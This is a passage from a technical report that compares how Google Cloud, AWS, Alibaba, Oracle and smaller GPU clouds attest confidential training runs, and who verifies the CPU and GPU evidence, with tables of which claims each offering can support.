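| 6. Whole run under these conditions | The machine's boot state and the GPU's state at each check, with no record of training between checks |
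| 7. Checkpoint is the output of the run | None |

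## What does Google Cloud attest?

The evidence on Google Cloud depends on which of three offerings the company rents. The first two use the same machine, `a3-highgpu-1g`, which has an Intel processor with TDX and one H100. The first is a plain confidential virtual machine, with an operating system that the company administers. The second, Confidential Space, runs a locked-down system image from Google and a single container, which is a program packaged with the files it needs. The third, `g4-standard-48`, has an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, which is a Blackwell GPU, and uses SEV, the older AMD technology.

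The plain A3 machine became generally available on 31 July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *release notes*. Confidential Space with an H100 followed on 29 April 2026, according to the *Confidential Space release notes*. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of the G4 machine on 23 June 2026.

According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get a confidential A3 machine only as a spot machine, which Google can take back at any time, or under a "flex-start" plan for at most seven days. They can reserve a G4 machine but not a confidential A3, so a month of confidential training on the A3's H100 will probably involve restarts.

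### What the Intel processor signs

On the plain A3 machine, the client's main evidence about the virtual machine is the TDX quote. Google Cloud classifies TDX as "hardware attested" because the TDX module stores all the measurements where the hypervisor cannot change them. The machine also has a vTPM, but the client can ignore it.

MRTD covers the virtual firmware, and RTMR[0] covers its configuration, including hardware tables from the host. Google's pages differ slightly on RTMR[1] and RTMR[2]. The register list puts the kernel in RTMR[2], while the token documentation puts it in RTMR[1] with the bootloader and includes the initial file system in RTMR[2]. The client can check which register holds the kernel by reading the machine's event log.

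RTMR[3] is for the user's own entries. It contains only zeros until software in the guest extends it, as in Google's example token from a TDX machine. Phala, whose software runs applications in confidential machines, uses the register for a hash of the application's configuration, a link to a key server and an instance identifier. The company in the running example could add the hash of its training script in the same way. It would also have to supply its own log of the entries, since the standard event log covers only RTMR[0] to RTMR[2].

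### Checking Google's firmware

Google signs a "launch endorsement" for each release of its virtual firmware. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes the contents, which let a client check the firmware in four steps:

1. The client reads MRTD from the quote and uses it as a file name to download the matching endorsement from Google's public storage.
2. It verifies the signature on the endorsement against Google's root certificate.
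3. It looks for the MRTD value in the endorsement's list. One firmware release has several permitted values, because the measurement depends on settings such as the amount of memory.
4. It takes the hash of the firmware file from the endorsement, downloads the file itself and checks that the hash matches.

The endorsement also contains a security version number, so the client can reject firmware that is genuine but too old.

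Google has published sample code that shows how it derives the launch measurements from the firmware file, so an outsider can match the file to the value that the processor signed. Google builds the firmware from an open-source project, Open Virtual Machine Firmware, but hasn't published the full source of its own version, so an outsider can't trace the file back to its source code. An outsider could still disassemble the compiled file, which customers couldn't do with Azure's closed firmware.

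Google has since added a way to connect a quote to a particular machine. When a virtual machine launches, Google puts a hash of the project number, zone and instance number into another register in the quote, MR_OWNER. Google's tool recalculates the hash and looks up the processor's identifier in a public registry of Google's hosts. The lookup gives some protection against quotes forged with keys extracted from a TDX processor that Google doesn't own, because that processor would not be in the registry.

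The tool gets the expected instance number from a service inside Google Cloud that the virtual machine can query. A remote client would have to get the number separately and calculate the hash itself. The client could then check that the quotes from before and after a restart came from the same instance, but this would not show that training resumed from the right checkpoint.

### What CENSUS could reproduce

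CENSUS, a security firm in Athens, tested an early-access A3 machine for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). The current version of the study is dated 25 April 2025, the day the machine entered public preview according to Google Cloud's *release notes*.

The team started from Ubuntu 24.04 and built a single file containing the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. After booting it, they compared the registers in the TDX quote with expected values:

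| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| MRTD | Reproduced with Google's tool |
| RTMR[0] | Not calculated in advance, because it varies more |
| RTMR[1] | Exact match |
| RTMR[2] | Still zero, because the machine started without the GRUB bootloader |

CENSUS concluded that a customer can reliably calculate the baseline measurements in advance. Its test only partly supports this, because the team took the expected values from the machine's own vTPM event log. The match therefore shows that the log and the quote agree. Predicting the register's value from the image file alone would have been stronger evidence.

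The team also rebuilt Intel's Quoting Enclave, which signs TDX quotes, from source and obtained the expected hash. They found no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module. They could verify Google's firmware file but had no source code for it, so trusting the firmware required "blind acceptance or significant reverse engineering".

The client also has to trust Intel. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so it could sign a false quote that passes every certificate check. The firm calls this unlikely, but the possibility means that a valid Intel signature doesn't by itself prove that the quote is true.

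### Joining the CPU and GPU evidence by hand

CENSUS also tried to attest the processor and the GPU together. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, had a composite method for this, but compatibility problems prevented it from working on Google Cloud. The team built its own method instead:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine.
2. The server creates a new key pair and certificate, then requests a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
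3. The client verifies the quote and opens an encrypted connection to the server, checking that the server uses the same certificate.
4. Over this connection, the server returns a token for the GPU, which the client checks with NVIDIA's remote verifier.

The quote connects the certificate to the virtual machine, and the encrypted connection shows that the GPU token came through that machine. But the server generates the nonce for the GPU check, so its operator could make it forward a token from a GPU elsewhere or reuse an old one. This is a serious weakness in the running example because the company runs the server. The method would help the client only if the measurements also identified the server program and showed that the company couldn't change it.

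Some of these conditions have changed since April 2025. The machine is now generally available, and Google has added the instance check described above. Confidential Space can put claims about the processor, the container and the GPU into one token. It has also supported Intel Trust Authority since 20 May 2026, but Google's announcement does not mention GPUs, so the announcement does not show that Intel's composite method now works there.

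The firmware's source is still a gap. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe an open-source host stack that Google and Apple built for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, using TDX and Blackwell GPUs. They expect the advances from this work to benefit all Google Cloud customers, but the stack is specific to Apple's system, so an A3 customer cannot assume that it runs on their machine.

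### Why the G4 machine's evidence is weaker

AMD's Secure Processor encrypts the G4 machine's memory but does not sign any statement about the software that started. The virtual firmware measures itself and stores the results in a vTPM that Google's hypervisor manages. Google's certificate authority certifies the vTPM's signing key. Google Cloud calls this "software attested" and acknowledges that it controls both the firmware and the vTPM.

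Someone who compromised the hypervisor could not change the registers in the A3 machine's TDX quote, but they could make the G4 machine's vTPM sign false measurements, including the entry that identifies the machine as a SEV machine. On Azure, the AMD-signed report ties the vTPM's key to the processor, but the G4 machine has no such link.

Even if the vTPM reports its measurements accurately, they do not identify Google's firmware precisely. Under the standard for PC firmware, PCR 0 includes a measurement of the complete firmware file, but Google omits it. Each new virtual machine starts with the latest firmware, so this measurement would change whenever Google rebuilt the file, even without a security fix. Google Cloud explains that customers' attestation checks would then fail for no good reason.

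Google's PCR 0 identifies the firmware only by its version number, so two different builds with the same number produce the same value. On the A3 machine, MRTD identifies the build. Google does not offer launch endorsements for plain SEV, so the G4 machine has no equivalent.

This is a bigger problem for a customer who distrusts Google than for the client in the running example. The vTPM runs in Google's hypervisor, where the company can't tamper with it, so the client can still use the vTPM's quotes as Google's statement of how the company's machine started.

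Google's announcement is less precise about the difference. Lugani and Narjala quote a G4 customer who needs "hardware-signed attestation" that both the CPU and GPU are running in a trusted execution environment. The GPU can sign its own report, but Google's documentation does not describe a hardware-signed report for the CPU of a SEV machine. Google offers SEV-SNP, which would provide one, but not on its confidential GPU machines.

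### The plain token has no GPU claims

Google's verification service, Google Cloud Attestation, can issue a token for either kind of plain machine, and Google's documentation includes an example of each. The SEV token contains the hardware type, the Secure Boot setting, the nonces and the machine's identity. It has no measurements, and its debug status is unavailable. The TDX token adds the debug status, MRTD and the four RTMRs.

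Neither example contains a GPU field, and the list of supported claims has none, so a client who receives only this token would not know that the machine has a GPU. The company has to obtain the GPU's evidence separately with NVIDIA's tools, as on Azure.

TDX support in this service appears recent. In August 2026, Google Cloud's attestation page still limited the service to SEV machines.

Google also advises customers not to use MRTD or RTMR[0] in access policies, because a firmware update can change them at any time. This is sensible for a server that has to keep working, but a client who ignores MRTD loses the measurement that identifies the firmware. The client would do better to accept any MRTD for which Google has signed an endorsement.

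The company installs the GPU driver itself on both plain machines. According to Google Cloud, Secure Boot restricts the machine to drivers signed by the operating system's distributor, but the company has to turn it on. As on Azure, the company could add its own signing key. The vTPM records the state of such keys in PCR 14, so the client should request that register too.

A GPU check can fail even when no one has tampered with the machine. Google documents a fault that makes the GPU's measurement record 9 differ from its reference value. Fixing this requires stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again, because rebooting from inside it does not help. It would be wise to run the check before starting a long training run.

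### What a Confidential Space token contains

Google designed Confidential Space for the problem in the running example, so that the other parties do not have to trust the "workload operator", the party that runs the machine. Its production image does not let the operator log in. A program called the launcher downloads the container, starts it and requests attestation tokens.

Suppose the company puts its training program in a container and starts it with a learning rate of 0.0002. The client sends a nonce, and the program requests a token that contains it. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* defines the fields, to which the table adds example values:

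| Field | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `eat_nonce` | The client's nonce | One to six values of 8 to 88 bytes each |
| `hwmodel` | `GCP_INTEL_TDX` | Type of confidential machine |
| `swname` | `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` | Google's image, after passing validation |
| `dbgstat` | `disabled-since-boot` | Production image; a debug image gives `enabled` |
| `image_digest` | A SHA-256 hash | The exact container image |
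| `args` | `python train.py --lr 0.0002` | The full command that started the container |
| `env` | `DATASET=corpus-v3` | Environment variables passed to the container |
| `cc_mode` | `ON` | The GPU's confidential mode |
| `driver_version` | `590.48.01` | NVIDIA driver version |
| `vbios_version` | `96.00.CF.00.01` | GPU firmware version |
| `ueid` | A long hexadecimal number | Identifier of the GPU |

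The last four fields are part of a group called `nvidia_gpu`. Other fields list environment variables and default commands that the operator has overridden, so the company can't change a setting that way without the attestation showing it.

If the company restarts the container with a different learning rate on the command line, the value of `args` changes. On Azure, the same change did not affect any boot register. On Google Cloud, the client can therefore get good evidence for the fourth claim, that a known training program ran with known settings.

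The digest identifies the container but does not describe its contents. A container might download another script after it starts and run that instead, and settings in a downloaded file would not appear in `args`. The client, or someone it trusts, needs to examine the image and confirm that the program takes its settings only from places that the token covers.

The data poses a similar problem. The digest covers starting weights or a dataset packed into the image, but an environment variable such as `DATASET=corpus-v3` contains only a name, and the company could store different data under that name. The program would have to hash the data and put the hash in a token, and the client would have to read the program to check that it does this correctly.

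### The driver's word about the GPU

Confidential Space supplies a field for the confidential mode, `cc_mode`, with the values `ON`, `OFF` and `DEVTOOLS`. NVIDIA's own token has no field that gives the mode directly. Google Cloud says the `cc_mode` claim "attests to the GPU driver only, not the entire GPU device."

A client should therefore trust `cc_mode: ON` only as much as it trusts the driver that reports it. Relying on the driver is less risky in Confidential Space than on a plain machine, because the company can't log in and install a modified one. The token also includes the VBIOS version and device identifier, which Google describes as belonging to an "attested" GPU, and the client should check those fields along with the mode.

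The `cc_feature` field is always `SPT`, for single-GPU passthrough, because Confidential Space supports only one GPU per machine. The GPU model is always an H100, so the G4 machine's GPU is not available in Confidential Space.

The `gcp_attester_tcb_status` claim shows that the processor's security version was up to date with Intel's reference values when Google began rolling it out. Intel may have published a fix since then, so the client should also look at the date in `gcp_attester_tcb_date`. The `image_reference` field gives the container's location, but it can't replace `image_digest` because the company could put a different image at the same location.

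The launcher also obtains a default token every hour. A series of these tokens with the same instance, GPU, digest and arguments would show that the container was present with the same settings each time a token was issued. The series would not show whether the program was training or waiting, and the token has no field that counts restarts.

### What NCC Group tested

*Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) describes a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Three consultants spent 34 person-days on it between 5 May and 2 June 2025. They read the launcher's source code, examined the system image and tested attestation on an Intel TDX machine with both Google's and Intel's verifiers. They did not test a GPU, which Confidential Space did not yet generally support, and TDX itself was outside the review's scope.

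The reviewers found no major vulnerabilities. They counted 12 issues and rated seven as low risk and five as informational. Most of the low-risk issues would make it easier to exploit another flaw. For example, nearly all system processes ran with full administrator rights, and AppArmor, a Linux security feature, was on but had no rules to enforce. The kernel supported signature checks on its modules but did not require them. That setting may matter more on a GPU machine, where NVIDIA's driver is a kernel module, but the reviewers did not examine that case.

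In one test, the consultants could not log in to a production machine, so they wrote a container that opened a remote shell, which let them type commands from outside. This did not break the image's protection, because Confidential Space is supposed to run whatever container the operator chooses. But a company could put the same feature in its training container and then change files or processes during the run without changing the digest or arguments in the token. The client can rule this out only by examining the container.

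The consultants also copied a token out of the machine and exchanged it elsewhere for access to Google Cloud services. A token is therefore evidence about the machine that obtained it, not about whoever presents it. This does little harm in the running example, because the client expects the company to pass the token on. It matters more when a server releases a decryption key to anyone who presents a valid token.

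Pey and colleagues also warn about debug images, which let the operator log in. A policy that doesn't exclude these images would accept a machine the operator can control. Pey and colleagues recommend requiring the field `support_attributes` to contain `STABLE`, a value debug images lack. The client can also check `dbgstat`.

### The three offerings against the seven claims

The table's entries for the two plain machines apply if the client has checked the CPU-side evidence and NVIDIA's report, and the company has added nothing of its own. The entries for Confidential Space apply if there is a valid token from a production image.

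| Claim | Plain A3 (TDX) | Confidential Space on A3 | G4 (SEV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Genuine CPU and GPU in confidential mode | Good for each chip, but no proof that they belong together | Good for the CPU; the driver reports the GPU's mode | Good for the GPU; Google's word for the CPU |
| 2. Known firmware | Google and NVIDIA vouch for it; outsiders can inspect Google's file but not its source | Same firmware, but the client relies on the verifier's check | NVIDIA vouches for the GPU's; only a version number for Google's |
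| 3. Known operating system and GPU driver | Good for the bootloader and kernel; the driver depends on Secure Boot and its accepted keys | Good, if the client trusts Google's image | As on the plain A3, but with Google's vTPM as the only witness |
| 4. Known training program and settings | None | Good, if someone has examined the container | None |
| 5. Known data and starting weights | None | Only for files packed into the container | None |
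| 6. Whole run under these conditions | The machine's boot state and the GPU's state at each check | The container and its starting settings at each token, with no record of training | The machine's boot state and the GPU's state at each check |
| 7. Checkpoint is the output of the run | None | None, unless the program puts the checkpoint's hash in a token | None |

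## What do Amazon and the other GPU clouds offer?

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents machines with the same H100 GPU as Azure and Google Cloud, but it documents no confidential mode for the GPU. A client asking about a training run on AWS can get a document about the virtual machine, signed by Amazon. Alibaba Cloud rents confidential GPU machines with one or eight GPUs. Oracle's confidential computing relies on AMD processors, and a version with NVIDIA GPUs is unconfirmed. Some smaller providers resell or build on other companies' hardware, so the client also has to find out who owns the servers.

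### What Amazon promises and what it signs

AWS's virtual machines, called EC2 instances, run on its Nitro System, in which separate cards handle networking, storage and management, and a small hypervisor only divides up the processor and memory. AWS states that its operators have no way to access an instance or the data a customer sends to a GPU, and it includes the controls behind this promise in its service terms. It therefore describes confidential computing as "always on" for every Nitro instance, using the term much more broadly than NVIDIA does.

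In September 2025, AWS launched EC2 instance attestation, which gives the client evidence it can check, unlike a promise about the design (AWS, 2025). Before then, a customer could lock its own administrators out of an instance but could not prove to anyone else that it had done so.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the procedure. In the running example it would work like this:

1. The company builds an "attestable" machine image, a disk image that contains the operating system, GPU driver and training program. The build also produces reference measurements.
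2. The company starts a GPU instance from the image. The NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that belongs to the Nitro System, records the boot in its PCRs.
3. Software in the instance requests an attestation document with the PCR values, which the Nitro hypervisor signs.
4. The client checks Amazon's signature and compares the values with the reference measurements.

Amazon's key management service can also act as the verifier and release a decryption key only to an instance with the right measurements. The attestation document includes a public key that the instance supplies, and the service encrypts its response with that public key. Someone who copied the document would therefore get a response they couldn't read.

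The procedure works on many GPU instances. In April 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed the P5 family, which has H100 and H200 GPUs, and several families with Blackwell GPUs.

### One hash for the whole image

According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR4 contains the hashes of the programs that start the machine. In an attestable image, the boot program contains further hashes and loads only binaries that match them, so PCR4 alone can identify all the code the image will run. PCR12 contains a hash of the command line passed to the boot program. The client has to check PCR12 too, because the same code can start differently with another command line.

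The client could instead check PCR7, which identifies the certificate that signed the boot program. The company could then update its image without the client changing its reference value. But older images signed with the same certificate would also pass, so PCR4 and PCR12 are better for a claim about one particular run.

This gives the client more information about the training program than Azure's standard evidence does. If the company stores `train.py` and its settings in the image, changing the learning rate there changes the reference measurement.

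The measurements cover only the initial boot state, as AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains, so the image itself has to keep the company from logging in and starting another program. According to the automatic transcript of a talk in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS product manager William Yap recommended leaving the remote-login program out of the image, installing only necessary packages, adding a firewall and making all file systems read-only.

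AWS leaves this configuration to the customer, so a valid document doesn't show that the company followed the advice. To check, the client, or someone it trusts, has to examine the recipe for the image and build the image from it.

A long training run also has to save checkpoints. It can't write them to a read-only image, so they go to other storage, which the boot measurements do not cover. After a restart, the attested program could resume from a checkpoint the company had replaced, and the PCR values would be the same.

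### No evidence from the GPU on AWS

None of the registers that AWS lists contains a GPU measurement. Yap told his audience that the GPU is "within the protected boundary" of the instance, but this describes who can reach the GPU and does not mean that the GPU has signed anything.

NVIDIA's confidential mode also requires the GPU to be attached to a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV host. As of July 2026, AWS supported SEV-SNP only on the M6a, C6a and R6a instance families, none of which has a GPU (*AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*). Suzaki tested TDX on Azure and Google Cloud but listed no TDX on AWS.

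On the GPU instances that AWS documents, the client must rely entirely on the Nitro hypervisor's signature, because neither the GPU nor the processor produces signed evidence for the client. The evidence also excludes the early boot firmware, because PCR0 and PCR1 always contain constant values. AWS keeps these values constant so that it can update that firmware safely.

| Evidence about | Azure and Google's A3 | AWS GPU instances |
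| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor and memory protection | AMD or Intel signs | Amazon's word |
| Virtual firmware | Measurement in the processor's report | Constant values |
| Operating system | Boot registers | Boot registers, signed by the Nitro hypervisor |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA's GPU signs | None |

As with Google's G4 machine, this matters most to a client who distrusts the provider. According to Kazuya's transcript, AWS cites a review of the Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps that would compromise AWS's security claims. But the review covered the system's design, so it isn't evidence about the particular server that ran a training job.

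In the running example, Amazon's signature is still a useful statement from a third party. With a carefully built image, the client could learn more about the training program on AWS than on a plain Azure machine, but much less about the hardware.

AWS also has an older product, Nitro Enclaves, which splits off an isolated virtual machine from an instance. An enclave gets only CPU cores and memory, with no persistent storage or external network, so it is unsuitable for GPU training.

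In *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, Buck (2026) announced on 1 December that the P7 machines, which use NVIDIA's newest GPUs, were on general sale. He describes their speed and capacity, but whether AWS will offer NVIDIA's confidential mode on them is unconfirmed.

### Oracle's AMD machines

Oracle's *Confidential Computing* describes a service on instances with second- and third-generation AMD EPYC processors, where virtual machines use plain SEV. As of August 2026, Ubuntu's *Enable confidential computing* also lists SEV for virtual machines, and it lists TSME for bare-metal servers. TSME encrypts all of a server's memory without requiring software changes.

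Neither plain SEV nor TSME gives a client much to verify. Plain SEV has the same weakness here as on Google's G4 machine, and TSME doesn't isolate a virtual machine from the hypervisor.

Oracle also tells customers about a "mutual exclusivity" restriction between confidential computing and Shielded Instances, its machines with Secure Boot and measured boot. A customer apparently has to choose between encrypted memory and boot measurements. A client who wants to know what the company ran would need the measurements.

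Oracle's bare-metal customers control the host, so they might be able to turn on NVIDIA's confidential mode themselves. Oracle has not confirmed that this works or that it supports doing so.

### Alibaba Cloud's one- and eight-GPU machines

Alibaba's `gn8v-tee` family combines Intel TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, updated on 14 March 2026, lists two sizes with one GPU and two with eight. The set-up guide gives only one location, a data-centre zone in Beijing. Elsewhere, Alibaba Cloud says the family is available through a sales representative in select regions, including some outside mainland China.

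Alibaba doesn't name the GPU. It has 96 GB of memory, and its firmware version begins with the same digits as the firmware versions of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Both facts fit the H20, a slower Hopper chip that NVIDIA sells in China.

The confidential machines have no vTPM, although the ordinary machines in the same series have one. The client therefore relies on the TDX quote for evidence about the boot, which is only a minor disadvantage.

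In the set-up guide, a background service puts the GPU in the ready state whenever the service starts, and the attestation check is a separate, later step. A working machine therefore doesn't prove that the check passed. The guide also has the customer build the driver's open-source kernel module on the machine, so a client would probably have no published hash to compare it with.

The check is local, so the client again needs the GPU's signed report, not just the result. Verifying the report elsewhere also reduces the client's dependence on Alibaba, which in the guide's set-up supplies the verification software from its own servers and runs the service for checking whether NVIDIA's certificates are still valid. The sample output shows that the software turns off the nonce that normally protects against replay of an old response from that service.

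The eight-GPU sizes use NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode, and the usual status command prints "CC status: OFF" even when the protection is working. Another command shows the actual mode. Attaching extra data disks can stop such a machine from starting, because the default bounce buffer, at most 1 GiB, runs out. Alibaba tells customers to enlarge the buffer to 8 GB before attaching the disks. That setting goes on the kernel's command line, so a client who predicts the boot measurements has to include it.

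The standard set-up has no step that measures the customer's program. Alibaba Cloud's *Build measured LLM inference environment on a heterogeneous confidential computing instance* adds TDX attestation to a chatbot service, so that users can check the service before sending it sensitive data. Another Alibaba Cloud guide explains how customers can run the open-source verifier Trustee themselves. Both guides cover running finished models, and it is unconfirmed whether an equivalent exists for training.

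### Phala and the application's hash

Phala supplies dstack, software that runs a customer's application inside another cloud's protected machine. Phala's *Attestation Integration* covers a version for Google Cloud's TDX machines and AWS's Nitro Enclaves. Google or Amazon therefore holds the hardware, and Phala adds a managed layer.

On Google Cloud, dstack adds entries to RTMR[3]. The most useful one to the client is the "compose-hash", the hash of a file that lists the application's containers and their settings. If the company in the running example changed the learning rate in that file, RTMR[3] would change too.

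The boot measurements cover the software that writes these entries, so the client has a reason to believe them once someone has examined dstack. The client has no such reason to believe entries that the company writes itself on a plain TDX machine. As in Confidential Space, the client also needs each container's digest, so the file has to list digests as well as names.

Phala combines the TDX quote with a quote from Google's vTPM. It puts a hash of one into the other:

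tpm_quote.qualifying_data = SHA-256(tdx_quote)

According to Phala, this ensures that both quotes come from the same virtual machine. The formula alone shows only that the vTPM signed its quote after the TDX quote existed. Someone could take a TDX quote from one machine and have another machine's vTPM sign its hash, so the client still has to trust the software that requests the two quotes.

Phala also describes the registers differently from Google. It puts the kernel in RTMR0, which Google uses for the firmware's configuration, so the machine's event log is again the better guide to what each register holds.

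*Attestation Integration* does not describe any GPU evidence. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, and whether dstack collects NVIDIA's report on Google Cloud is unconfirmed.

### Containers and marketplaces

Confidential AI, the vendor that published the SEV-SNP primer, runs a version of Kubernetes on confidential virtual machines. Kubernetes distributes containers across many machines, called nodes. The customer supplies containers and does not have to administer a whole machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the launch measurement covers the node but not the containers, because nobody knows at launch which containers will run there. Two different containers on one node therefore have the same attestation.

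With evidence about the node alone, the client could not distinguish the promised training program from any other job on it, so Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each workload. Its key server releases a secret only to the expected container image with the expected arguments. The same image with a different learning rate on its command line would get no key. The processor's maker, the GPUs and the owner of the hardware are all unconfirmed.

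Spheron runs a marketplace for GPUs in other companies' data centres. Spheron says it does not offer confidential mode on demand. A customer must commit to reserved capacity, and Spheron then works with the data-centre partner to enable the mode in the server's and GPU's firmware. Its guide covers the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell GPU.

The partner holds the physical machine, so a client worried about attacks on the memory bus needs to know who the partner is. Attestation doesn't reveal this, because an AMD, Intel or NVIDIA certificate identifies a genuine chip but not the building it is in.

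### The offers compared

"Unconfirmed" in the table means that the provider may offer the feature but its own documents do not confirm it. The dates show how recent the information is, since these offers change quickly.

| Provider | CPU technology | GPU | Source of GPU evidence | Is the application measured? | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, P5 and P6-B200/B300 | Nitro; no SEV-SNP or TDX | H100, H200, B200, B300 | None | Yes, if the customer builds an attestable image that contains it | April to July 2026 |
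| AWS, P7 | Unconfirmed | Rubin | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 1 December 2026 |
| Oracle | AMD SEV; TSME on bare metal | No confidential GPU confirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | August 2026 |
| Alibaba Cloud, `gn8v-tee` | Intel TDX | One or eight, 96 GB each; model unconfirmed | NVIDIA's signed report | Not in the standard set-up | 14 March 2026 |
| Phala, dstack | Intel TDX on Google Cloud; Nitro Enclaves on AWS | Unconfirmed on Google Cloud; none on AWS | Unconfirmed | Yes, in RTMR[3] or the enclave's PCRs | Undated |
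| Confidential AI | Confidential virtual machines; maker unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Through an added workload identity | Undated |
| Spheron, reserved only | Unconfirmed | H100, B200 | Presumably NVIDIA's signed report | Unconfirmed | Undated |

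## Who runs the verifier, and does its verdict tie the GPU to the virtual machine?

The client in the running example can check the evidence itself or accept a signed verdict from a verification service. Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA and Intel each run such a service. These companies also made parts of the hardware or firmware that their services check, so a verdict is rarely independent of the maker. A verdict on a CPU and a verdict on a GPU may refer to two different machines.

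### Five ways to get a verdict

*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) counts the verifier as part of the relying party's trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could deceive the relying party. Someone who stole a verifier's signing key could issue a validly signed token for a machine that does not exist.

Microsoft Azure Attestation turns evidence into claims and checks them against policies that customers can configure. Microsoft's list of environments the service covers includes confidential virtual machines and TPMs but no GPUs. In a 2026 post about the H100 machine, Microsoft also says the service assesses only the virtual machine. The client already relies on Microsoft for the paravisor, so using the service adds only the risk that someone compromises the service or its keys.

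Google Cloud Attestation gives customers less control. Google says the service collects endorsements from the hardware makers but applies reference values and policies that Google maintains. Customers can apply their own rules only afterwards, to the fields in the token. The service issues two kinds of token. To check one, the client has to fetch Google's current public key. The other contains a certificate chain that the client can check offline against Google's root certificate, so it is better for archiving.

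NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks only NVIDIA's own devices. NVIDIA also runs the servers for reference values and certificate status, so the same company makes the GPU, defines its correct state and judges whether the GPU matches it. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks NRAS highest. That ranking makes sense compared with a check inside the training company's virtual machine, which that company could falsify, but less so compared with a client's own check of the GPU's signed report.

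Intel Trust Authority accepts a TDX quote together with evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. It verifies the quote itself, but according to Intel (2026) it forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS by default, checks the certificate on NVIDIA's response and copies NVIDIA's GPU verdict into its own token.

Intel's service isn't fully independent of the cloud provider either. NCC Group (2025) found that the service uses reference values and policy data from Google's infrastructure when it checks a Confidential Space machine. Intel could hardly avoid this, because Google builds the virtual firmware and only Google can say what the firmware's hash should be.

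| Verifier | Operator | Evidence it accepts | Reference values and policy | What the client also has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure Attestation | Microsoft | Confidential virtual machines and TPMs; no GPUs listed | Microsoft's baseline for Azure machines, with configurable policies | Microsoft's service and signing keys |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | vTPM evidence (SEV) and TDX quotes; GPU fields only in Confidential Space | Google's | Google's service and signing keys |
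| NRAS | NVIDIA | NVIDIA devices | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA's service and signing keys |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | TDX quotes and NVIDIA GPU evidence | Intel's for the processor, the cloud's for its firmware, NVIDIA's for the GPU; customers can write policies | Intel's service and, by default, NVIDIA's |
| Local checking | The client | Any raw evidence | The makers' reference values, with the client's own policy | The checking software and the makers' data |

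Using more verifiers does not always make the client safer. Sardar argues that several verifiers enlarge the trusted base, because one broken verifier breaks the whole system. That is true when each verifier checks a different component, because a false GPU verdict from NVIDIA would make a composite result wrong even if Intel did everything correctly. But a client could send the same TDX quote to both Google and Intel and require both to accept it, so an attacker would have to deceive both services.

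### Local GPU checks still need NVIDIA

A client that runs NVIDIA's open-source verifier can check the signature and compare the measurements without asking NVIDIA for a verdict. The client still needs NVIDIA's signed reference values for the comparison, and NVIDIA's server to check whether any certificate has been revoked. If NVIDIA published a wrong reference value, the local check and NRAS would give the same wrong result.

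Intel's service has an optional local GPU verifier with the same limit. According to Intel, it replaces only the request for a verdict, and the reference values and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. The option mainly helps with reliability. Without it, Intel's service returns an error and no token when NRAS is down, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA guarantees no service level to users without an NRAS access key. A client who wants a check every hour for thirty days should decide in advance how to treat a missing token, since the cause may be an outage at NVIDIA.

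NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores copies of the reference values and certificate status on the customer's premises. It can work on a network with no internet connection. The data still comes from NVIDIA, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get access. A stored copy can be out of date, so a client might accept a certificate that NVIDIA revoked the day before.

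To verify the CPU side, the client similarly needs AMD's or Intel's certificates and the cloud's reference values for its firmware. It also has to replay the event log. Google Cloud recommends using established software such as go-eventlog for this, because home-made tools can be exposed to a known vulnerability in how the logs handle event types.

### What "passed" means depends on the policy

Two honest verifiers can reach different verdicts on the same processor. Intel regularly publishes security updates for TDX, and a verifier reports whether the machine has them. In Google's tokens, a good status means that the platform was up to date when Google began its firmware rollout. Google Cloud states that it does not guarantee that its machines keep up with Intel's current values, so a verifier that checks against those values may report the same machine as out of date.

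If Intel has published a fix that Google has not yet installed, a verifier that uses Intel's newest data could report the processor as out of date, while Google's token could still give a good status. Both results would be correct because they are based on different baselines, so the client needs to know which baseline each result uses.

A token can have a valid signature even if the machine did not pass. Intel's documentation includes a sample composite token with a TDX status of "OutOfDate" and six security advisories, while the overall GPU result is true. Intel's service signs the token and leaves the relying party to decide whether to accept the machine. One of Intel's sample policies tests only the overall GPU result, so on its own it would accept this machine. Intel describes most of its sample policies as fragments to combine, and the client would have to add a rule for `attester_tcb_status`,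 the field that holds the processor's status.

The sample token in the draft by Kostal and colleagues is more misleading, because it gives an outdated processor a favourable summary. The TDX part has the status "OutOfDate" and two advisories, yet both its verdict and the whole machine's are "affirming". The GPU part is also "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its boot firmware. The sample is only an illustration, and its fields are inconsistent, since one identifies the GPU as a Hopper chip and others as a Blackwell chip. It shows that the format permits such a verdict, but not that any real verifier would issue one. A client should still read the fields below the summary.

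### Keeping the raw evidence

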